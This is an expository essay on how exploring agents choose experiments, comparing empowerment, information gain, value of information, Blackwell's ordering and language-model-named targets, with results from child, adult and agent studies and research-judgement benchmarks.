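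In one test, the agent saw a small square on a grid of 12 by 12 pixels and could move it up, down, left or right. It learned features that matched the square's horizontal and vertical positions, even when up to half its actions failed or were replaced by random ones. A network trained only to reconstruct the image reconstructed it equally well but did not separate the two positions. In another test, the agent could move two handwritten digits and learned all four coordinates.

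This avoids the problem of rotated factors because the actions determine a set of axes, but those axes depend on how the agent moves. If its four actions had moved the square diagonally, features for the two diagonals would have had perfect selectivity, and the agent could have learned those instead.

*Independently Controllable Factors* acknowledges that some factors are not controllable, and its main version also trains the features to reconstruct the whole image. *Disentangling Controllable and Uncontrollable Factors of Variation by Interacting with the World* (2018) added obstacles that the agent could not move, and used a second network to represent them. It reports that the features trained for control can ignore the obstacles, and presents this as an advantage. That is true for an agent that only has to track the square, but not for one that has to cross the grid and so needs to represent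 the obstacles.

### Things the agent cannot reach

A pure information criterion has neither of these biases, because expected information gain does not depend on whether the agent could have changed the outcome. The plate has a high score even though nobody can alter its number.

An agent can also gain information about variables that people care about but that it can't control. If a patient has an untreatable disease with probability one half, an exact blood test provides 1 bit, as much as a trial can provide about whether a pill works. Similarly, a weather forecast provides information about rain. The agent's empowerment over the disease and the rain is zero because its actions can't affect either.

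An agent that seeks information is limited by what its actions can affect. If the three lamps in a row were behind glass, it could not switch one by hand to find out how they are wired, so it would move on to something else. When the target is causal structure, the agent will therefore spend more time on things it can manipulate, even though its reward includes no bonus for control.

People face the same limit but often overcome it. Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025) give the example of the moon and the tides in *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*. Saying that the moon causes the tides means that moving the moon would change them, although nobody can move it. An agent might reach the same conclusion if a law it had learned from falling apples also fitted the moon.

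An agent can also learn about things it can't change by using things it can move, as Sontakke and colleagues' robot did when it sorted blocks by mass. An agent might similarly learn about the weather by hanging out a wet cloth for an hour on each of 20 days and sorting the days by whether the cloth dried. This works only if the variable the agent can't change affects the outcome of something it can do.

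Even an agent that seeks empowerment can have a reason to learn about things it can't change, such as the weather. Klyubin and colleagues note that knowing the state of the surroundings may increase the capacity of the channel. Suppose a boat has two sail settings and two possible landing places, and the wind, which is equally likely to blow from either side, determines which setting leads to which place. A wind vane raises the sailor's control over where the boat lands from zero to 1 bit. The blood test would be useless to an agent that seeks empowerment if the result gave it no new options, but a patient may still badly want to know the result.

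### What babies, children and adults prefer

Babies seem to enjoy control for its own sake. In 1970s experiments described by Yiu and colleagues, the psychologist Rovee-Collier tied a ribbon from a baby's foot to a mobile above the crib, and three-month-olds learned to kick to make it move. Other researchers let babies control a mobile or a pattern of lights by turning their heads on a pressure-sensitive pillow. The babies kept doing this even when they only glanced at the result to check that it had worked. They smiled and cooed when the effect depended on their actions, but not when it happened independently. Sloan, Jones and Kelso found in 2023 that babies alternate between kicking and keeping still, which tests the connection but makes the mobile move less.

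Yiu and colleagues then tested older children and adults in two studies.

#### The star machines

The first study had 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults with a mean age of 28. They watched a narrator put stars into three machines, each with a large, a medium and a small slot. One machine always produced the same size of star. Another produced a star that matched the size of the slot. The last produced the three sizes at random. Everyone saw three results per slot, or 27 in all, and the results stayed on the screen.

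The machine with matching slots has an empowerment of log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. The other two have zero empowerment because the choice of slot doesn't affect what comes out. The random machine's output has 1.58 bits of uncertainty, so an agent that sought surprise would prefer that machine.

The researchers added an extra-small slot to each machine and asked for a star smaller than any so far. The new slot on the matching machine was correct, and 46% of children and 81% of adults chose it. When participants then had to make large, medium and small hats, children chose a suitable slot 56% of the time and adults 87% of the time. Participants could also transfer what they had learned from size to brightness. When asked for a dim light bulb, 48% of children and 69% of adults chose a correct slot, compared with 17% expected by chance.

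Finally, the researchers asked participants which machine they would keep to make new things for work, and which they would keep to play with. The table includes some percentages worked out from the reported test statistics.

| Machine | Children, work | Children, play | Adults, work | Adults, play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching slots | 49% | 31% | 75% | 59% |
| Always the same | 31% | 34% | 18% | 21% |
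| Random | 20% | 35% | 7% | 20% |

(The paper prints the adults' 7% as 66.7%, but that must be a misprint, because 75% had chosen another machine.)

In the second study, 66 children and 60 adults used two machines. One let them control a star's size but varied its brightness at random, and the other did the reverse. Participants had to ignore one kind of variation to learn about the other. When asked for an extra-large star, 46% of children and 63% of adults chose the correct slot out of eight. For an extra-bright star, 42% and 70% did. When asked which machine they would keep to make bigger things, 73% of children and 80% of adults chose the one that controlled size. For brighter things, 71% and 88% chose the one that controlled brightness.

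Yiu and colleagues conclude that people use increases in empowerment as a guide to building causal models. The studies show that children can tell control from randomness and use control in new situations. They are weaker evidence that people want control for its own sake, because most of the questions were about making a particular product, which a random machine does poorly. The question about play comes closest to testing an intrinsic preference. Adults still favoured the controllable machine, but the children's choices were spread almost evenly. The researchers suggest that children may be especially sensitive to information gain, or that their answers were noisier. Information gain does not explain an interest in the random machine very well, since someone who understands that it is random has nothing more to learn from it.

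#### Exploring an open world

*Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025) studied free play in *Crafter*, a simplified game in the style of *Minecraft*. The researchers analysed 26 children (mean age nine) and 24 adults, who could each play for up to 20 minutes with no stated goal or visible score. They counted achievements, such as collecting wood and building tools, and compared the players with artificial agents. Two of the agents had intrinsic rewards: APT, which rewards varied states, and NovelD, which rewards moving from familiar into unfamiliar territory. A third was rewarded for achievements, and a fourth acted at random.

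Adults explored better than both intrinsically motivated agents on every measure. The trained agents needed more than 100 times as many steps as people to reach similar performance. The agent rewarded for achievements also beat the intrinsically motivated ones on most measures, and it averaged about as many achievements per game as adults.

Lidayan and colleagues also scored everyone's play for entropy, information gain and empowerment. Among both children and adults, players with higher entropy or empowerment tended to unlock more achievements. Information gain had no such consistent relationship with achievements. Entropy rose quickly at first and then levelled off, whereas empowerment rose steadily. The researchers suggest that agents might do best to seek variety early and control later.

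The study's proxy for information gain is a count with diminishing returns. Trying an action in a given situation earns 1 bit the first time, 0.58 the second and 0.42 the third, whether or not anything happens. A player can therefore score well by trying many useless actions, as Lidayan and colleagues point out. Lindley's measure would give no credit for an action whose failure the player already expected, so the result is stronger evidence against this proxy than against information gain itself.

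The link between empowerment and achievements comes partly from how the two are measured. The game's achievements mark meaningful changes a player can bring about, and the empowerment score adds up the control a player has experienced in each situation, so discovering how to make a pickaxe raises both. The study also had few participants, and Lidayan and colleagues say their scores depend on how they grouped similar states.

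They review earlier studies with differing results. Brändle and colleagues found that people playing *Little Alchemy*, a game about combining elements, preferred to make things that allowed more combinations later. Melnikoff and colleagues linked empowerment to feeling absorbed in an activity. But other studies found that people seek information, novelty or progress in their own performance, so no single intrinsic reward accounts for human exploration.

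Children who voiced goals such as "I need meat!" while playing *Crafter* also did better. Among the ten who talked enough to analyse, the share of remarks that expressed a goal correlated with the rate of achievements at 0.8. The share of questions showed no such relationship. Ten children are too few to settle the matter, but the result suggests that goals, as well as control, matter to exploration.

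### Control over one's own model

Dai, Gopnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Is Worth Representing?*, apply empowerment to the agent's model of the world. In what they call representational empowerment, the agent's actions are edits to its own model, such as adding a variable or removing a link, and the outcome is the model that results. To measure it, they look at which goals the agent can achieve with the edited model:

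R = max I(U; Γ(Z)),

where U is a sequence of edits, Z is the resulting model and Γ(Z) lists the goals that the agent achieves when it plans with Z. Without Γ, four different names for the same variable would count as 2 bits of control. With Γ they count for nothing, because the name has no effect on what the agent can achieve.

#### Choosing a level of detail

In a test of this idea, seventy adults had to work out how the temperature, colour and weight of some flasks affected one another. At each step they chose which property to change and whether to see the effects in two, four or eight bands. More bands showed more detail but also more noise. The participants did four tasks of up to 20 steps each, followed by goals such as bringing a flask's weight to level 3.

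Participants chose the medium level of detail 43% of the time, the finest 38% and the coarsest 19%. Their use of the medium level rose from 35% in the first task to 46% in the last. Those who used it more achieved slightly more goals (a correlation of 0.24), and those who used the finest level more achieved fewer (−0.29).

In the main analysis, representational empowerment best predicted the choice of detail, and ordinary empowerment best predicted which property people would change. These results are fragile, because Dai and colleagues had to reconstruct what each participant believed at every step, and they tried 12 ways of doing so. Across these, representational empowerment was the best predictor of detail more often than any other rule, but its typical advantage over a model without any of these rules was close to zero.

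#### The simulations

The simulations gave stronger results. Dai and colleagues generated 30 random causal graphs of ten variables. For each graph, an agent worked through five training tasks and five held-out ones, with 1,000 interventions per task. The noise was lowest at the medium level of detail. The table shows the F1 scores for how accurately the agents recovered the graph in the held-out tasks.

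| Rule for choosing detail | Rule for choosing interventions | Held-out F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Representational empowerment | Ordinary empowerment | 0.703 |
| Representational empowerment | Information gain | 0.596 |
| Representational empowerment | Representational empowerment | 0.592 |
| Representational empowerment | Random | 0.507 |
| Information gain | Ordinary empowerment | 0.425 |
| Information gain | Information gain | 0.383 |
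| Random | Ordinary empowerment | 0.376 |
| Random | Random | 0.365 |
| Ordinary empowerment | Ordinary empowerment | 0.120 |

Ordinary empowerment was the best rule for choosing interventions, probably because it favours properties that affect many others, and changing those reveals more of the graph at once. It was by far the worst rule for choosing the level of detail. It picked the finest level 97% of the time, because more bands mean more states to steer between, but noise at that level hid most of the causal links.

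Information gain did little better than chance, which is surprising because the task was to learn a graph. The reason seems to be that the version used in the simulations gave all three levels of detail about the same score, even though interventions could reveal 99.7% of the links at the medium level and only 19.5% at the finest. Lindley's measure subtracts noise, so an accurate calculation should have favoured the medium level. As with *Crafter*, the comparison is better evidence about an approximation than about information gain itself.

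Representational empowerment failed when the researchers made the coarsest level the most reliable. It still selected the finest level on 91% of decisions, and its held-out score fell to 0.139.

#### Where the goals come from

Representational empowerment depends on a list of goals, which the researchers supplied in these experiments. When Dai and colleagues let the set of goals grow with the level of detail, the rule made predictions of people's choices worse. They also prove that a rule which rewards achievable goals and applies a small penalty for every part of the model will discard anything that doesn't help to achieve a goal on the list. If the list includes only things the agent can bring about, such a rule will discard knowledge of an untreatable disease.

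In a further experiment on two families of grid-based games, a language model proposed both the goals and the concepts, and the agent kept the concepts that helped. On held-out levels, the agent succeeded 47% of the time in one family and 48% in the other, compared with 3% and 6% for a version that kept every reliable concept.

One held-out level required the agent to put one object next to another, then do the same with a second pair. Every method succeeded less than 15% of the time. The language model's training goals had all involved a single object or the agent's own state, so even when it proposed the concept "next to", the concept was useful for none of them. Dai and colleagues rightly say that the rule behaved correctly on the goals it had, but this means that whoever or whatever proposes the goals also determines which relations the agent can learn to value.

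### A defect or a human trait

Humans are drawn towards control, at least early in life. Yiu and colleagues describe experiments in which two-year-olds watched a hand push a toy car into a block, which turned on a light. The children then pushed the car into the block themselves. When they had instead seen the car move on its own, they looked expectantly towards the light but did not try to turn it on. Until about age four, children seem to need to see someone act before they treat a regularity as something they could use.

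People eventually learn about things they can't control. Yiu and colleagues describe a progression from learning the effects of one's own actions, to learning the effects of other people's, to learning about causes that nobody acts on, such as the moon. An agent rewarded only for its own empowerment can't take the last step unless the knowledge gives it more control over something else. An agent whose features leave out what it can't control is worse off, because it may never notice those things. In both cases, favouring what the agent can control is a defect if it is supposed to learn whatever matters to people.

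Favouring what an agent can control is much less of a defect as a way to decide where to act first. In Dai and colleagues' simulations, agents that intervened where they had the most control learned more about the causal graph than agents that intervened at random. An agent could choose its first actions this way and still judge what it had learned by information gain, so it could still read a barometer or a blood test. It would still be biased towards what it can reach, but better instruments would reduce that bias without any change to its reward.

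## When an informative experiment is also a useful one

Lindley designed information gain for cases where no decision depends on the result. A person at the bench does have a decision to make, namely whether to swallow the pill. For such cases decision theory has the value of information: how much an agent's expected payoff rises if it sees the result of an experiment before it acts. Write U(a,θ) for the payoff of action a when the truth is θ. The value of experiment d is

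VOI(d) = Σ p(x|d) max_a E[U(a,θ)|x] − max_a E[U(a,θ)].

The sum is the average payoff of an agent that sees the result x and then takes the best action. The last term is the payoff of acting straight away.

Suppose that taking medicine is worth 10, taking poison is worth −100, and leaving the pill alone is worth 0. If medicine and poison are equally likely, swallowing the pill has an expected payoff of ½ × 10 − ½ × 100 = −45, so the agent leaves it alone and gets 0. An exact test lets the agent swallow the pill only when it is medicine, for an average payoff of 5. The test is therefore worth 5, and the agent should run it if doing so reduces the payoff by less than 5. Reading the plate provides 100 times as many bits but is worth nothing, because no number on the plate would change what the agent does.

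Even bits about the pill don't convert into value at a steady rate:

| Test of the pill | Information gain (bits) | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Right 90% of the time | 0.53 | 0 |
| Right 95% of the time | 0.71 | 2.25 |
| Always right | 1 | 5 |

At these stakes, the agent should swallow the pill only if it is at least 91% sure the pill is medicine. A test that is 90% accurate can never make it that sure, so the agent leaves the pill alone whatever the result.

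A test can also be worth a lot while providing almost no information. If an agent is already 99.9% sure the pill is medicine, an exact test provides only 0.011 bits. But if the loss from poison is 100,000 instead of 100, the agent should not swallow the pill untested. The test will find medicine 999 times in 1,000, and the agent can then swallow the pill safely, which makes the test worth 9.99.

An agent that considers only the value of its next experiment can overlook experiments that are useful only together. Suppose it can run two 90% tests whose errors are independent. Each is worth nothing alone, but together they are worth 3.55, because two favourable results make the agent 99% sure. This agent would run neither test, whereas one that counts bits would start at once. Bits can therefore be the better guide early in a long investigation. They can also be calculated without payoffs, which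 an agent without a task doesn't have.

### Comparing experiments without knowing the stakes

Some experiments are better than others whatever the stakes. In the early 1950s, David Blackwell proved that experiment E is at least as valuable as experiment F for every prior and every set of payoffs exactly when somebody who sees only E's result can simulate F's. They do this by applying a fixed rule, which may involve chance, to E's result. The rule can't depend on which world is the true one, and its outputs must have the same probabilities as F's results in every possible world.

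An exact pill test, for instance, can reproduce a 90% test if one reverses its result one time in ten, but no rule can make the 90% test reproduce the exact one. Reproducing F is enough because anyone who can imitate its result can do whatever they would have done with the real one. By the theorem, if no rule reproduces F, then F is the better experiment for some decision.

For many pairs, neither experiment can reproduce the other. The pill test and the plate are one such pair. Two tests of the same pill can be another, for example if a strict test flags all poison and half of all medicine, while a lenient test flags half of all poison and no medicine.

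| Test | Information gain (bits) | Value if medicine is worth 10 and poison costs 100 | Value if medicine is worth 100 and poison costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.31 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Lenient | 0.31 | 0 | 2.5 |

With the first set of stakes, the agent will swallow the pill only if it is nearly certain that the pill is medicine, and only the strict test can make it that certain. With the second set, the agent would swallow the pill without any test, so the only useful result is proof that the pill is poison, which only the lenient test can provide.

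Blackwell's order is therefore partial, meaning it leaves some pairs unranked. Any score that gives every experiment a single number has to rank or tie those pairs, which adds priorities that the order doesn't contain. Information gain never contradicts Blackwell's order, since an experiment whose results can reproduce another's always gains at least as many bits. But using it to rank the plate above the pill also assumes that a bit about one thing is worth as much as a bit about any other.

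### The alarm and the display

Viteri and colleagues use Blackwell's idea to compare whole policies. In their definition, one policy explores at least as well as another if its records, given enough time, can be used to reproduce any finite record of the other to any desired accuracy, in every possible world.

In the alarm machine example, an agent either inspects the machine at startup, to learn whether the alarm will ever ring, or keeps the display and plays with it. It observes the alarm either way. An agent that inspects can reproduce a player's record, because it knows the display's rule and can use it to generate digits and colours, then copy its own readings of the alarm. A player can't reproduce the result of the inspection, because the alarm could still ring later, however long it has been silent. It can do no better than guess by tossing a coin, which is wrong half the time. Inspecting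 is therefore strictly better exploration, yet several common rewards favour playing.

One is a count bonus, which gives a reward of 1/√n the nth time the agent makes the same observation. An agent that inspects sees almost only zeros afterwards, so its bonus shrinks. By the paper's bounds, its total bonus over 10,000 steps is at most 202, while an agent that keeps pressing a button gets at least 278. Playing is the best policy for any run of 64 steps or more.

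Rewards for prediction error and for empowerment also favour playing. Both results hold for every discount rate, so making the agent more patient doesn't help.

Information gain does better. Under the paper's prior, there is a 50% chance that the alarm never rings, and if it does ring, each possible delay is half as likely as the one before. The agent then has 2 bits to learn, and inspection provides 1 of them immediately. An agent that maximises information gain will always inspect if it counts the bits from a fixed number of steps or discounts later bits at any constant rate. If it adds up all the bits it will ever receive, inspecting and playing tie at 2 bits, because a player eventually learns as much on average by listening.

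This tie is less serious than it may look. After ten silent readings, a player puts the chance that the alarm will ever ring at about one in 1,000. The player fails the test only because the definition requires the player to be accurate in every world, including those where the alarm rings after a million readings. An agent with a sensible prior loses little except time, and even a slight discount breaks the tie in favour of inspection.

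Other measures of belief change can lead an agent to choose the less informative experiment. In another example, there are 16 equally likely worlds, which the agent can tell apart with four bits. One option reveals all four bits at once. The other reveals three of them, one at a time, and never the fourth. Information gain is higher for the first option, at 4 bits compared with 3. Orseau and colleagues proposed an alternative reward, the sum of the absolute changes in the agent's probabilities. Under this reward, learning all four bits at once earns 1.875, while learning three bits one at a time earns 1 for each, or 3 in total, so the agent chooses the second option.

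### When there is time to learn everything

Viteri and colleagues prove that when there are finitely many possible worlds, each with some prior probability, a policy that explores strictly better than another also has strictly higher total information gain. If some policy can reproduce the records of all the others, the policies that maximise information gain are exactly the ones that can do so.

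The proof requires that there be a least likely world. If that world has prior probability a and the average error across all worlds is ε, the error in any one world is at most ε/a. With ten equally likely worlds, an average error of 0.1% means an error of at most 1% in each. The alarm can ring after any of infinitely many delays, so there is no least likely world and the argument fails.

The theorem's result is useful at the bench if the agent has two steps. The agent then tests the pill and reads the plate, and its record has the answer for anyone who later has to make a decision about either. With only one step, no policy can reproduce all the others. In the paper's version, there are two unknown bits and the agent can read only one. If it reads the first with probability s, its errors in reproducing the two readings are (1 − s)/2 and s/2. Reducing one error increases the other, so Blackwell's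 order can't rank any two values of s. An agent without time for both experiments has to prioritize, and if it uses information gain, it does so by the number of bits.

### The two buttons

The same paper has a theorem about compression progress in an environment with one hidden bit and two buttons. The first press of one button reveals the hidden bit, while the first press of the other gives a random bit. Every later observation repeats the first, whatever the agent does. The agent's compressor, including its description language and any background knowledge, is fixed before anybody decides which button is which.

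Either button gives the agent a record of its own presses and a single bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, that repeats forever. Any policy therefore has the same expected compression progress under both wirings of the buttons. Under one of the two wirings, a policy that maximises this progress presses the random button first, and the agent then earns the highest possible reward without ever learning the hidden bit.

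The theorem shows only that one best policy fails under one wiring, not that every best policy fails or that both wirings cause trouble. It also assumes an ideal compressor with unlimited computing power and an agent that adds up its progress without discounting. A compressor given the wiring might score the two buttons differently, and Viteri and colleagues leave that case open. Information gain does favor the right button, by 1 bit to 0, but only because its prior includes the wiring, so the two criteria start from different information. The example is still a precise version of the problem with the pill and the coin under the cup, where a score based only on the records can't be used to tell which experiment is about the world, because both produce records that look alike.

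### A score built from Blackwell's order

Viteri and colleagues also construct a score that rewards every strict improvement in exploration, with any number of worlds. They list enough possible experiments to represent all the others, measure how badly the agent's record would reproduce each one, and subtract a weighted average of these errors from 1. Someone again has to choose the weights, which determine which experiments matter most when the agent can't cover them all. The score is also impractical as a reward because, even with two simple worlds, no algorithm can calculate it to any desired accuracy for every policy a computer could follow.

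The paper tests simplified versions on 22 small problems with four or eight possible worlds each. One version minimises the average error in reproducing all 128 three-step plans, and another minimises the largest error. The paper compares them mainly with the Brier reward, which resembles information gain but measures certainty by squared probabilities. Each method first chose a three-step policy for every problem. The researchers then gave the methods more steps and counted, for each method, the problems in which its new record could reproduce the records of all six earlier policies to within 2%.

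| Reward | Successes with four steps (of 22) | Successes with five steps (of 22) |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest average error | 4 | 14 |
| Smallest maximum error | 4 | 16 |
| Brier | 6 | 10 |
| Information gain | 5 | 8 |
| Count bonus | 3 | 5 |
| Random actions | 1 | 4 |

The new scores were best with five steps but not with four. With a tolerance of 1% instead of 2%, the Brier and average-error scores tied at five steps, with 9 successes each. The count bonus hardly improved on random actions.

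In a test of three-step policies against the hardest of 32,768 four-step plans, the average-error score beat Brier on 18 problems and lost on two. But a policy that minimised the maximum error while keeping at least the same Brier reward beat the average-error score on 15 and lost on six. In 21 of those 22 comparisons, neither policy could reproduce the other's records, so the results mostly reflect which compromise suited the test. In an earlier benchmark, the new approach had no wins, five ties and five losses against Brier. The researchers designed the later comparisons after looking at the problems, and they don't claim that their scores are generally better.

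### Naming the target

If every score favors some questions over others, the designers may as well choose those priorities openly. The simplest way is to count only the bits that an experiment's result X provides about a chosen quantity φ, which makes the score I(φ;X). When φ is whether the pill is poison, the test scores 1 bit, while the plate and the coin under the cup both score zero.

The chosen quantity can also be a future observation. Suppose a pharmacist has two batches of pills, each equally likely to be all medicine or all poison, and 90% of customers will receive pills from batch A. Testing one pill from either batch gives 1 bit of information about the stock. But if the score is the average information about what will happen to the next customer, testing batch A earns 0.9 bits and testing batch B earns 0.1. This approach suits an agent whose designers know what kinds of cases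 it will face but not what decisions anyone will make about them.

Bits about the right quantity still aren't the same as value, as the strict and lenient tests show. Methods based on rate-distortion theory go further and derive the target from the payoffs. The theory comes from data compression, where it gives the smallest number of bits that can describe something if a certain amount of error is acceptable. Here the error is the payoff that an agent loses by not taking the best action. The function

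R(D) = min I(θ;A), with an average loss of at most D,

gives the least information about the truth θ that the agent's action A must carry. The minimum is over all rules for choosing A.

For the pill, a loss of zero requires 1 bit. A loss of 5 requires no information, because an agent that always leaves the pill alone loses 5 on average compared with one that knows whether it is medicine or poison. For a loss of 1, about 0.6 bits are enough. The agent could, for example, swallow four-fifths of all medicine and no poison. The number on the plate doesn't matter here because it doesn't affect the loss. An agent can use this method to find the least it needs to learn for a given standard of performance, and stop exploring once it has learned that much.

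An agent can also use the method to choose its variables. The physicist who measured the oil needed 4 bits to record its temperature. A cook who only has to decide whether to start frying needs a single 1-bit variable, "ready". If the payoffs also included a penalty for burning the food, the method would add a second variable, "too hot".

### Who supplies the target, and what if it is wrong

The quantity, the future cases and the payoffs all have to come from outside the agent, usually from its designers. The designers face the same choice when they pick a hidden test set for measuring compression progress, and they can choose badly in several ways.

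They may misjudge the stakes. Suppose they tell the agent that the penalty for poison is 5 instead of 100. Swallowing the pill untested then seems to have an expected payoff of 2.5, and testing it first seems to add only another 2.5. If running the test reduces the payoff by 3, the agent will skip it and swallow the pill, with a true expected payoff of −45.

The people who specify the target may choose a proxy for what they care about. If the target is what the pill bottle's label says, the agent can gain its one bit of information by reading the label, whether or not the label is correct.

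They may also leave something out. Suppose the plate carries the combination to a cabinet containing an antidote. An agent whose only target is the pill gives the plate a score of zero and never reads it, so it has no chance to discover the omission. An agent that seeks information about everything would read the plate first.

An agent with the wrong target is therefore harder to notice than an agent with no target, because it may look efficient while the other visibly wastes time. Untargeted exploration is a good way to catch what the designers forgot when there is plenty of time, but it is much too slow when the agent has only three steps before somebody swallows the pill. A sensible compromise is to use most experiments on the named target and reserve some for everything else, although nobody can say in general how many to reserve.

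### Asking a language model

Designers can't name a target for every situation an agent will meet. OMNI, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2023, uses a language model to name targets, in effect by prompting it for what a human would want to learn next. Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that this has worked in practice.

Asking a model for its opinion is not the only option. Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDiscovery*, measure how much an experiment changes what a language model believes. Their system explores a dataset without a research question, as follows:

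1. A language model proposes a hypothesis about the data and a way to test it.
2. The system asks the model 30 times whether the hypothesis is true and counts the answers.
3. The model writes and runs code to carry out the test.
4. The system asks another 30 times, now showing the model the results.
5. A formula combines both sets of answers into a belief before the test and a belief after it. If the average belief crosses 50%, the result counts as a surprise.
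6. A search procedure proposes further hypotheses, mostly along lines that have already produced surprises.

Suppose 24 of the first 30 answers are "true", which gives a belief of 78%. If only 3 of the second 30 are "true", the combined belief falls to 45% and the result is a surprise. If 8 are "true", the belief falls to 53% and the result doesn't count as a surprise. The original version measured the change by the divergence of the new belief from the old, so the method is a form of information gain that targets one hypothesis at a time.

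On 21 datasets from fields such as biology and economics, the system found 5% to 29% more surprises than other search methods when each could test 500 hypotheses. Agarwal and colleagues also compared their reward with three others based on asking the model directly whether a hypothesis is surprising, interesting or useful. Three people rated each of more than 500 hypotheses from these searches. The table shows the average ratings on a scale from 0 to 1.

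| Reward for the search | Surprising to people | Interesting to people | Useful to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured change in belief | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Model says it is surprising | 0.11 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Model says it is interesting | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Model says it is useful | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

Measuring belief was by far the best way to find results that surprised people, but it made no difference to how interesting or useful people found those results. The paper concludes that interest and usefulness are too subjective to measure well. The ratings fit equally well with another explanation, that surprising results are no more useful than unsurprising ones. All four searches drew their hypotheses from the same language model, which may already have limited them to the kinds of questions scientists ask. If so, the system avoided the equivalent of number plates mainly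 because of the model's proposals, not the reward.

The raters' judgements also have limits. The paper calls them domain experts, but they were recruited online and needed only a master's degree or doctorate in a broad technical field. They typically spent about 20 minutes on 20 hypotheses. Surprise was nearly as common among raters who said they knew a dataset's field well (0.62) as among those who didn't (0.64), which is some reassurance that limited expertise didn't distort the results.

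An update in February 2026 shows how much the measured beliefs depend on the formula. The model was 96% sure that health is a strong predictor of lifespan. When the researchers showed it 25 facts for the claim and 25 against, its stated belief dropped to 51%, as if it had started with no opinion. Their formula, which combines the earlier answers with the later ones, gave 74%, which is arguably more reasonable. The update also adds a setting for how heavily new evidence counts, so the size of a surprise depends partly on the value the researchers choose.

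### Testing models' research judgement

Whether a language model can be trusted to pick targets depends on how well it judges research. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested this in *TASTE*, using AI safety research proposals. A language model wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals that a researcher scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale and was strongly confident about.

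The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preferences on 60% of the pairs. Another human researcher would agree on an estimated 77%, and guessing would give 50%. Because there were so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so even Fable 5 was barely distinguishable from chance. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

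Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If those are part of the 92, it was right on only about 4 of the other 18, where both proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models give too much weight to how well a proposal fits the question in such cases. The numbers are small, but an agent has to make this kind of choice, between several ways to study one question, when it picks its next experiment.

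The human standard is uncertain. Researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time before the discussions and the filtering. A reader commenting on *TASTE* estimated that people spent about ten minutes on each proposal and that the models used very little computation, too little in either case for a considered opinion.

Models do much better when somebody else has chosen the problem. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave 20 models eight open-ended tasks like those that leading AI companies work on. Each model designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same separate coding agent ran the experiments for every model. The score was how much compute the model needed to match the best human expert on each task. Claude Opus 5.5 used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), and a run cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's.

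The contrast between the two benchmarks is only suggestive, because they differ in many ways. For example, one compares models with people's opinions and the other with measured results. But the contrast fits the rest of the evidence. An agent with a fixed problem and a score to improve can learn from its own results whether an experiment was worth running, but it has no comparable way to learn whether the problem was worth solving. Other tests also find weaknesses in judgement. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six recent models met the standard that the research group Epoch AI expects of its employees, and that they struggled to pick out the key findings on research tasks. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SoundnessBench*, assembled a much larger set of 1,099 machine-learning proposals with reviewers' scores, but those scores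 rate whether the methods are sound, and an experiment with sound methods can still address an unimportant question.

### What teaches a person may not teach a machine

Better judgement about research wouldn't remove Herrmann and Schmidhuber's objection to OMNI, which is that people and machines don't learn from the same things. A language model also has no special access to the limits of its own knowledge, so it must guess what it could learn next, much as it would for another learner. Herrmann and Schmidhuber allow that people and machines may eventually find the same things interesting, but see no reason to assume that current models are close to that point.

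*AutoDiscovery* offers some indirect evidence that an agent should measure what it learns instead of asking a language model to predict it. When the researchers asked a model directly what was surprising, the search found few results that surprised people. Measuring the change in the model's beliefs worked about six times as well. The evidence is indirect because the study tested whether people were surprised, not whether the model learned anything.

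A language model could still name the target, such as whether a pill is poison, and measured information gain could then select the tests. The model would only need to supply what it may have learned from people, but this fails when it misses something. If nobody has ever written about the number on the plate, the model has no more basis than the designers for predicting that it opens the cabinet.
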